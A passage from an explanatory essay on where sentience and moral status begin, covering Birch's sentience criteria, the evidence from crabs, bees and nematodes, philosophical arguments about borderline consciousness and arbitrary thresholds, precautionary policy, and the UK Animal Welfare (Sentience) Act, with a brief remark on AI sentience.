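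The argument from potential doesn't help a virus or a crystal either. An embryo may become someone who could look back on having been spared, but a virus particle will never develop a stronger moral claim than it has now. A law that protected borderline life could not copy the 14-day limit, because viruses and self-copying crystals follow no common timetable. It would have to list the features that matter, as Moris and colleagues do for embryo models.

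## Animals at the edge of sentience

Sentientists ask where sentience begins rather than where life begins. They can leave the dispute over whether viruses are alive to biologists, since hardly anyone thinks a virus experiences anything. Their doubtful cases are animals such as crabs, bees and worms, which are clearly alive but may or may not be able to suffer.

According to Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), some people are unsure whether birds are sentient, others have doubts about fish, and most have doubts about invertebrates such as octopuses and crabs, whose ancestors separated from ours at least 560 million years ago. Birch points out that if every animal is sentient, then so are the dust mites that fill our beds and carpets.

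### Crabs, bees and a worm with 302 neurons

Many animals have nociceptors, nerve cells that respond to damage or to things likely to cause it. Signals from these cells can trigger a movement without any feeling. After a spinal injury, for example, a paralysed leg may pull back from a pinprick that the patient cannot feel. Jerking away from an electric shock is therefore only weak evidence that the shock hurts the animal.

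In 2021, when the British government was deciding which animals a new welfare law should cover, Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, led a team that looked for better evidence of sentience. The team reviewed more than 300 studies using eight criteria. Four concern the nervous system: whether the animal has nociceptors, whether its brain has regions that combine information, whether the two are connected, and whether painkillers or anaesthetics change its reactions. The others concern behaviour: whether the animal weighs harm against benefit, protects its wounds, learns to avoid harm in sophisticated ways, and seeks out painkillers when injured. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2025) defends this approach, under which meeting five of the eight criteria is enough for the law to treat an animal as sentient.

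The evidence for sentience in crabs is fairly good. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel of Queen's University Belfast gave hermit crabs small shocks through wires attached to their shells. Crabs in a type of shell that the species prefers tolerated stronger shocks before leaving than crabs in a less popular type. A simple reflex would not depend on the quality of the shell. In a later experiment, shore crabs learned within a few trials to avoid a shelter where they had received shocks. Birch's team concluded that true crabs meet five of the criteria for sentience.

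The evidence for insects is at least as strong. In 2022 Matilda Gibbons, Lars Chittka and colleagues offered bumblebees a choice of feeders, some of them heated to 55 °C. The bees avoided the hot feeders when all the feeders were equally sweet, but used them more when the cool ones were less sweet. A review that Gibbons and others published the same year found that adult flies and cockroaches meet six of the eight criteria. However, Craig Eisemann and colleagues pointed out in 1984 that insects keep walking on crushed legs, and that a locust may go on feeding while a mantis eats it. Birch responds to such evidence that an animal might feel no pain and still have other good or bad experiences, so he also looks for signs such as attention, working memory and planning.

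The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. It flees from heat, and morphine makes it slower to do so. When hungry, it is more likely to cross a band of harmfully concentrated fluid to reach the smell of food. According to *The conscious nematode*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, there is ample evidence that nematodes meet four of the eight criteria for sentience used by Birch's team. The team counts even three as "substantial evidence" of sentience.

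The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine reasoned in the opposite direction in 2020, assuming that these worms are not conscious and inferring that nociceptors, trade-offs and learning are poor signs of consciousness. Neither side has made a logical mistake, but they began with different estimates of how likely the worms were to be conscious, and further experiments of the same kind will not settle which estimate is right. If Irvine is right, the case for crabs is also weaker, because it relies on the same signs.

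Birch places nematodes below crabs and insects, among the animals that researchers should study further. SelfAwarePatterns' *The edge of sentience in animals* (2024) describes him as fairly confident that nematodes merely respond to stimuli. It adds that he rules out plants and single-celled organisms altogether, because he finds no credible evidence that they feel anything.

### Not knowing, or nothing to know

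Whether a nematode is sentient could be unclear for two reasons. There may be a fact about whether the worm feels anything that nobody has discovered, in which case more research could help. Or the worm may be a borderline case of sentience, which more research could not resolve, just as counting the hairs of a man with thinning hair may not settle whether he is bald.

People usually assume that there is a fact about whether an animal at the edge of sentience is conscious. Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, notes that we expect science to tell us whether an octopus is conscious, but not how few hairs make a man bald. The philosopher David Chalmers similarly wrote that we cannot "define the mouse's experience into or out of existence".

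Chin thinks this attitude relies too much on discovery. He expects scientists to find several overlapping properties in the creatures they consider conscious, and argues that each research group may legitimately stipulate which one it means by "conscious". Such a stipulation may work in a laboratory, but it is no more useful in ethics than stipulating a meaning for "alive".

### The case against borderline consciousness

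Whether there could be no fact of the matter about an animal's sentience depends mainly on consciousness. A creature is conscious in the relevant sense if there is something it is like to be that creature. It is sentient if some of its experiences also feel good or bad.

In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon (2016) argues that consciousness cannot have borderline cases. He starts with vague words in general and claims that whenever something is a borderline case, some description of it shows a competent speaker why. For example, a man who is 5 feet 10 inches is a borderline case of "tall" among ordinary European men, and stating his height is enough to show this.

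Simon then turns to zombies, which in philosophy are imaginary beings physically identical to us but without any experience. Many philosophers think zombies are conceivable, even if they could never exist. If so, nobody can work out from physical facts alone that a creature has experiences. Nor could anyone work out from a complete wiring diagram that a slug was borderline conscious, because they would then know that it was not clearly a zombie. The same would be true of a person falling asleep, even with a record of every neuron.

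The remaining possibility is to describe the experience itself, but a faint or confused experience is still an experience. Simon concludes that no description could show why a creature is a borderline case, and therefore that there are no borderline cases.

Even if Simon is right, sentientists still lack the sharp line they might want. Simon accepts that it can be vague whether an experience is a pain or a tickle. A snail might then be definitely conscious but only a borderline case of sentience, because its experiences are neither clearly unpleasant nor clearly neutral. Mendelovici and Bourget, in *Michael Tye, Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, would reply that such an experience feels a definite way, whatever we call it. That is plausible, but an experience that feels a definite way can still be a borderline case of an unpleasant one.

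The philosopher Michael Tye reached a similar view by a different argument. According to Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), Tye used to think that consciousness was vague, but in his 2021 book he found that two plausible claims conflict. One is materialism, the view that consciousness consists in something physical, such as information being widely available in the brain. Such things come in degrees, so materialism seems to imply that consciousness has borderline cases. The other is that consciousness has no borderline cases, because we cannot conceive of any.

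As a solution, Tye proposes that even the most basic particles have a bare form of consciousness with no particular content. When particles make up a brain state that represents the world and is ready to guide action, this bare consciousness transfers to the whole state. Rocks and trees have no such states, so they are not conscious as wholes, although their particles are. The bare form is sharp because every particle has it, while rich consciousness like ours can be vague. In Tye's view, we think our own consciousness is sharp because we confuse the two.

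In a review of *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, David Papineau points out that the transfer in this solution depends on how the particles are arranged, and Tye admits that it can be vague whether they are arranged in the right way. An animal on the border would then be as puzzling as before. Mendelovici and Bourget make the same objection, and also question whether there was a conflict in the first place. A materialist could identify consciousness with brain rhythms between, say, 39.12409825 and 40.185282624 hertz, which would give it a sharp boundary. It would be difficult, though, to explain why consciousness begins at that number and not at one slightly lower.

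### Schwitzgebel's case for it

Schwitzgebel argues that borderline consciousness must exist. He sees only four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, a sharp line divides the conscious from the rest, or some cases are borderline. He sets aside the first two, partly because people who accept them usually still need to distinguish creatures like us from a pair of electrons. That leaves a sharp line or borderline cases.

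A sharp line between having and lacking consciousness might mark a large change, as when water freezes and many of its properties change at once. Schwitzgebel finds no comparable jump between animal species or in fetal development, and he does not find one in every transition between sleep and waking. If consciousness appeared suddenly while memory, attention and behaviour hardly changed, it would seem to make almost no difference to what an animal does.

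Alternatively, the line might mark the arrival of a tiny amount of consciousness. Schwitzgebel asks which animal would have so little. A lizard has complex vision, so if it sees consciously at all, it presumably sees more than a single grey dot. The same is true of ants and snails. Looking for the simplest possible experience leads to systems as simple as a thermostat, and so nearly to the view that everything is conscious.

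He has a good answer to the complaint that nobody can imagine a borderline experience. People who try are asking what it would be like to be in a state that is not definitely like anything, so their failure shows only that the task is impossible. Similarly, a child who cannot picture 3*i* sheep, where *i* is the square root of minus one, has not found a fault in mathematics.

The same answer works against Simon, who argues from the limits of our descriptions to the limits of what exists. Schwitzgebel notes that people in 1500 may have thought that gold shaded gradually into lead and that life had a sharp boundary, and they were wrong about both. But he assumes that consciousness arises from ordinary, graded features of brains, and he acknowledges that someone more certain that borderline cases are impossible could reject that assumption. For materialists, his argument is stronger than Simon's,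 since a sharp line would mean that some exact quantity in the brain mattered for no apparent reason.

Schwitzgebel does not say which animals are borderline, because the answer depends on which theory of consciousness is true. If consciousness requires the flexible learning found in bees but apparently not in sea hares, land snails may be borderline. If it requires sophisticated thoughts about oneself, even some social mammals and birds may be.

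### Why this degree and not the one below?

It would be odd for moral status to begin at an exact number of hertz. Floris and Timmer (2025) argue in "Arbitrariness and the Threshold for Moral Status" (*Politics, Philosophy & Economics*) that this kind of problem affects every theory of moral status. Suppose that moral status depends on a capacity that comes in degrees, and that a being needs degree 5. It is hard to see why 5 should be enough when 4, or something barely below 5, is not.

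Many philosophers reply that the threshold is merely vague, and that vagueness is harmless. Almost everyone agrees that three is too young to vote and thirty is old enough, even if nobody can name the right age in between. Floris and Timmer think this reply confuses two defects, arbitrariness and vagueness. A threshold is arbitrary if there is no good reason to put it at one degree rather than another, and vague if there is no fact about whether some degrees are enough.

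Floris and Timmer give two reasons why a vague threshold does not escape the objection. First, if the unclear range runs from 4 to 6, someone can ask why it does not start at 3.9. A being just inside the range would have indeterminate moral status and a being just below it would have none, although the two hardly differ. Second, they argue that vagueness is tolerable only when little is at stake. A parent can tell a child to come home when it gets dark, but whether a being has any claim on us seems too important to depend on a vague threshold.

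Their first reason is weaker than it looks, because the edges of the unclear range can themselves be vague, as they can with borderline persons. Their second reason is better. Even if vagueness has no sharp edges, it does not explain why so much should change within a narrow range.

Floris and Timmer argue that all-or-nothing properties do not help either, using Paul Taylor's test of being a "teleological centre of life" as their example. They grant, for the sake of argument, that an organism either passes this test or fails it. But passing depends on having other features, and Taylor mentions reproducing and adapting to a changing environment. They ask what principled reason there is to require these features and not a slightly different set. If reproduction is required, for example, sterile mules fail the test.

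Taylor could answer that having a good of one's own is what counts, and that reproduction is only a typical sign of it. This is a fair defence, but he would still have to say which features give a thing a good. If being alive comes in degrees, as Malaterre thinks, biocentrists also face the original objection, because they would have to say how alive a thing must be to have moral status.

Sentientists can say that any sentience at all is enough for moral status, which seems to spare them from having to say how much is needed. Floris and Timmer object to a similar view about autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices, because we have no principled account of when the underlying abilities add up to even minimal autonomy. Physics explains the freezing point of water, they argue, but nothing comparable explains where autonomy begins.

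This reply is less convincing for consciousness. Simon's view implies that nature rather than philosophers draws the line. Ebert (2018) similarly argues in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism* that full and equal moral status must rest on a property that a being either has or lacks, and that doesn't itself depend on a threshold. He tentatively proposes the capacity for consciousness. Floris and Timmer concede in a note that some abilities may "click" together to produce something as basic as consciousness. But if Schwitzgebel is right, consciousness also has a graded basis, and Ebert's proposal fails for the same reason as the others.

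### The mouse, the dolphin and the child

Floris and Timmer propose keeping thresholds but having moral status change only a little at the threshold itself, which they call the moderate discontinuity view. Beings just above a threshold may have somewhat higher moral status than beings just below it, but a large difference in status must come mainly from a large difference between the beings themselves.

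They illustrate the view they reject with an example in which the threshold for a higher level of moral status lies at degree 5 of some capacity. A being at degree 4 has a moral status of 4, whereas a being at degree 6 has a moral status of 10. The second being is only slightly more capable, yet its interests count for much more. Nobody can justify putting the threshold at 5 rather than at 4 or 6, so nobody can justify this jump.

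They then put a mouse at the bottom of the scale, a dolphin at degree 4, a three-year-old child at 6 and an adult at 10. Many people believe that the child and the adult have equal moral status, far higher than any animal's. According to Floris and Timmer, these beliefs cannot both be right. If the child and the adult are equals, the gap in status between the dolphin and the child must be modest, and so must the gap between the dolphin and the adult. If the adult ranks far above the dolphin because the adult is much more capable, the adult also ranks above the child. Since hardly anyone will accept that adults rank above children, they conclude that people do not have far higher moral status than animals such as dolphins. Minor human benefits, such as entertainment, could not then justify harming dolphins.

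The argument depends on putting the child just above the line. A critic could appeal to the argument from human nature, which holds that a child is as much a person as an adult. But anyone who uses that argument to rank children far above dolphins will find it hard to deny the same rank to a fetus.

The rejected view and the proposed one also differ little in Floris and Timmer's own example. A moral status of 10 is two and a half times a moral status of 4, and they allow that, on their view, the child's interests might count twice as much as the dolphin's. "Moderate" evidently has no clear boundary either. A smaller step at the line reduces the unfairness, but unless the step disappears completely, which they allow as one version of their view, two beings barely above and below degree 5 still differ in status for no good reason.

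Their proposal would also apply at the bottom of the scale, where moral status begins. If sentience emerges gradually, a snail that barely has it should count for little more than a worm that barely lacks it, and putting the line slightly too high or too low would do little harm. But if consciousness starts suddenly in animals that already have complex senses, the first conscious animals might feel a great deal, and a law that put the line just above them could fail to protect them from real suffering.

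### Precaution and probability

Practical decisions cannot wait until philosophers agree about borderline cases. Birch recommends asking whether a being is a sentience candidate, which current evidence can answer, instead of whether it is sentient. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), he sorts beings into sentience candidates, investigation priorities and neither. A being is a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience and is rich enough to help people design precautions. It is an investigation priority if it falls short of this standard but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and human activities affect it in ways that might then call for precautions.

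His candidates include all adult vertebrates, octopuses and their close relatives, adult insects, and most decapods, the group that contains crabs and lobsters. He classes nematodes, spiders, snails and insect larvae as investigation priorities.

Birch urges caution mainly because the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. Treating an animal as sentient when it feels nothing wastes money and effort, but treating a sentient being as if it felt nothing can cause terrible suffering. He gives the example of Kate Bainbridge, whose doctors presumed her unconscious for about five months after a brain inflammation. She later reported that having her airway suctioned had hurt and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain.

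A small gesture and a ruinously expensive ban can both count as cautious, so Birch wants precautions to be proportionate to the risk. He would ask whether a measure is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent with how people treat similar risks, and he would let panels of ordinary citizens decide. His own suggestions include licences for insect farms and bans on octopus farming and on boiling animals alive without stunning them first.

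The American philosopher Jeff Sebo has defended a more arithmetical approach, which multiplies the probability that a being is sentient by the weight its interests would have if it were. If a bee has a one in ten chance of being sentient, its interests get a tenth of the weight they would have if it were certainly sentient. The method avoids a sudden jump in treatment at any particular level of evidence. It can also allow for doubt about moral theory. In *Moral Circle Explosion* (2022), Sebo lists the views that duties extend to all rational, all sentient or all living beings. Someone who thinks the last view, biocentrism, has a small chance of being true could give even bacteria a small weight.

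Tiny weights add up under this method, a problem biocentrists also face with bacteria. The world's soils contain roughly 440 billion billion nematodes. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being sentient, and a millionth of a person's weight if it is, together they count for as much as 440 billion people. Someone could avoid this result by ignoring very small probabilities or refusing to add up interests across species, but either change gives up part of the method.

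Birch avoids the calculation because he does not think that benefits and costs can be measured on a common scale. He relies instead on a threshold, under which precautions are due only if sentience is a "realistic" possibility, and someone could ask why a slightly less realistic possibility does not count. His middle category makes this threshold less abrupt, since an animal just short of being a candidate is researched rather than neglected. This is close to what Floris and Timmer recommend for moral status.

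Precaution and expected value are both methods for acting when the facts are unknown. If a snail is a borderline case and there is no fact about whether it feels anything, there is no hidden suffering to guard against and no probability to estimate. Giving the snail's interests partial weight might still make sense, but because of what the snail is like rather than because of uncertainty about it. Floris and Timmer blur this distinction when they define a vague threshold as one that leaves no fact to know, then suggest handling it with precaution or expected value. In practice, nobody can yet tell whether a snail is a borderline case or a clear case whose status is unknown, so caution remains reasonable as long as it might be the latter.

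### A line in British law

Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers all vertebrates other than humans, all cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) and all decapods (crabs and their relatives). The government promised the law after Britain left the European Union, whose Lisbon Treaty recognises animals as sentient beings. According to Birch, the first draft covered only vertebrates, but animal welfare organisations objected and the government asked his team about cephalopods and decapods. A committee reports on whether ministers have properly considered how their policies affect the animals covered by the Act, and ministers must respond to its reports in Parliament.

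The Act's boundary does not follow the evidence exactly. Birch says that officials had ruled out other invertebrates from the start, so the omission of insects does not mean that anyone examined them and found them insentient. The Act excludes bees, although they weigh avoiding heat against getting sugar, much as hermit crabs weigh avoiding shocks against keeping their shells. It excludes brine shrimps because they are not decapods, but it covers all prawns, even though Birch's book classes the suborder that includes the most commonly farmed prawns as only an investigation priority. Fischer and colleagues explain that governments usually have evidence about a few species and apply it to a whole group, partly because of precedent and partly for simplicity.

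This arbitrariness is fairly easy to defend. Everyone who applies the law can recognise a decapod, just as everyone can count fourteen days for embryos. The Act also lets ministers add other invertebrates by regulation. It requires them to consider welfare but does not fix how much weight to give it, so they can treat a prawn and a dog differently although the Act covers both. The Act's practical effects have been gradual. In December 2025 the government said that boiling live crustaceans was not an acceptable way to kill them and promised guidance.

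Briffa and Sneddon (2026), biologists who commented on Birch's book, think it makes a compelling case for continued research, although researchers have not worked out how to define and measure sentience. The line in the Act will therefore probably move, which Birch would welcome because he wants people to revisit such decisions whenever important evidence appears.

AI systems raise a problem that crabs do not. Birch warns that a language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing how people express feelings, so it can produce the signs of pain whether or not it feels any. He would rely instead on features of how a system processes information, and he wants regulation to anticipate advances in the technology. He also takes seriously the possibility that a computer copy of a nematode's nervous system could be sentient if the worm is, a question he discussed with 80,000 Hours. Lori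 Marino, another commentator on his book, denies that AI could ever be sentient. Schwitzgebel argues in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* that a designer could make information available to only some parts of a system, which might leave the system neither definitely conscious nor definitely not.

### Life and sentience compared

The boundaries of life and sentience both have clear cases on either side and, in between, things that meet some of the usual criteria and fail others. A virus evolves but does not metabolise, and a nematode has nociceptors and can learn but may have no inner picture of its surroundings. Part of the difficulty in both cases is deciding which criteria matter. Papineau has argued that even "conscious" may not refer to a single property. He suggests that when traders introduced a petroleum product that looked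 and worked like whale oil, there may have been no answer to whether the old word for whale oil applied to it. Similarly, there might be no answer to whether an octopus is conscious if its brain has one of the features that go together in humans but lacks another.

There seems to be something to find out about whether an octopus is sentient. A biologist who knows every molecule of a virus and every step of an infection has nothing left to discover about whether the virus is alive, and can only decide how to use the word. But a biologist who knew as much about a crab could still wonder whether electric shocks hurt it. Benovsky thinks nothing is alive apart from how we describe it, but treats consciousness as a real property for roughly this reason.

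Papineau doubts that this contrast will last. He says that many people in the nineteenth century would have denied that anything could be borderline alive, because they believed in a vital force that a thing either had or lacked. Biologists have since given up the vital force and now call viruses borderline cases. Papineau suggests that people may believe consciousness is sharp only because they still picture it as an extra non-physical ingredient. Tye replies that if our concept of consciousness changed in the same way, it would turn out that nobody had ever felt anything, which he considers absurd. Papineau answers that we could give up the extra ingredient and still accept that people have feelings, just as biologists gave up the vital force and still accept that some things are alive.

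Scientists proposed a vital force to explain life, but nobody ever observed one, whereas people feel their own pain directly. So there is better reason to believe in facts about pain than there ever was to believe in a vital force. Still, the question of whether an animal feels pain may not always have a yes-or-no answer. Schwitzgebel accepts that consciousness is real and that humans plainly have it, but he thinks some animals fall between conscious and not conscious.

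For a sentientist, mistakes about which things are sentient matter more than mistakes about which things are alive. If biologists wrongly class viruses as lifeless, they overlook no experience, but if they wrongly class crabs as insentient, cooks may boil millions of animals that feel it. Lawmakers can leave "alive" undefined indefinitely, but while they put off a decision about an animal that may be sentient, people go on treating it as if it were not.
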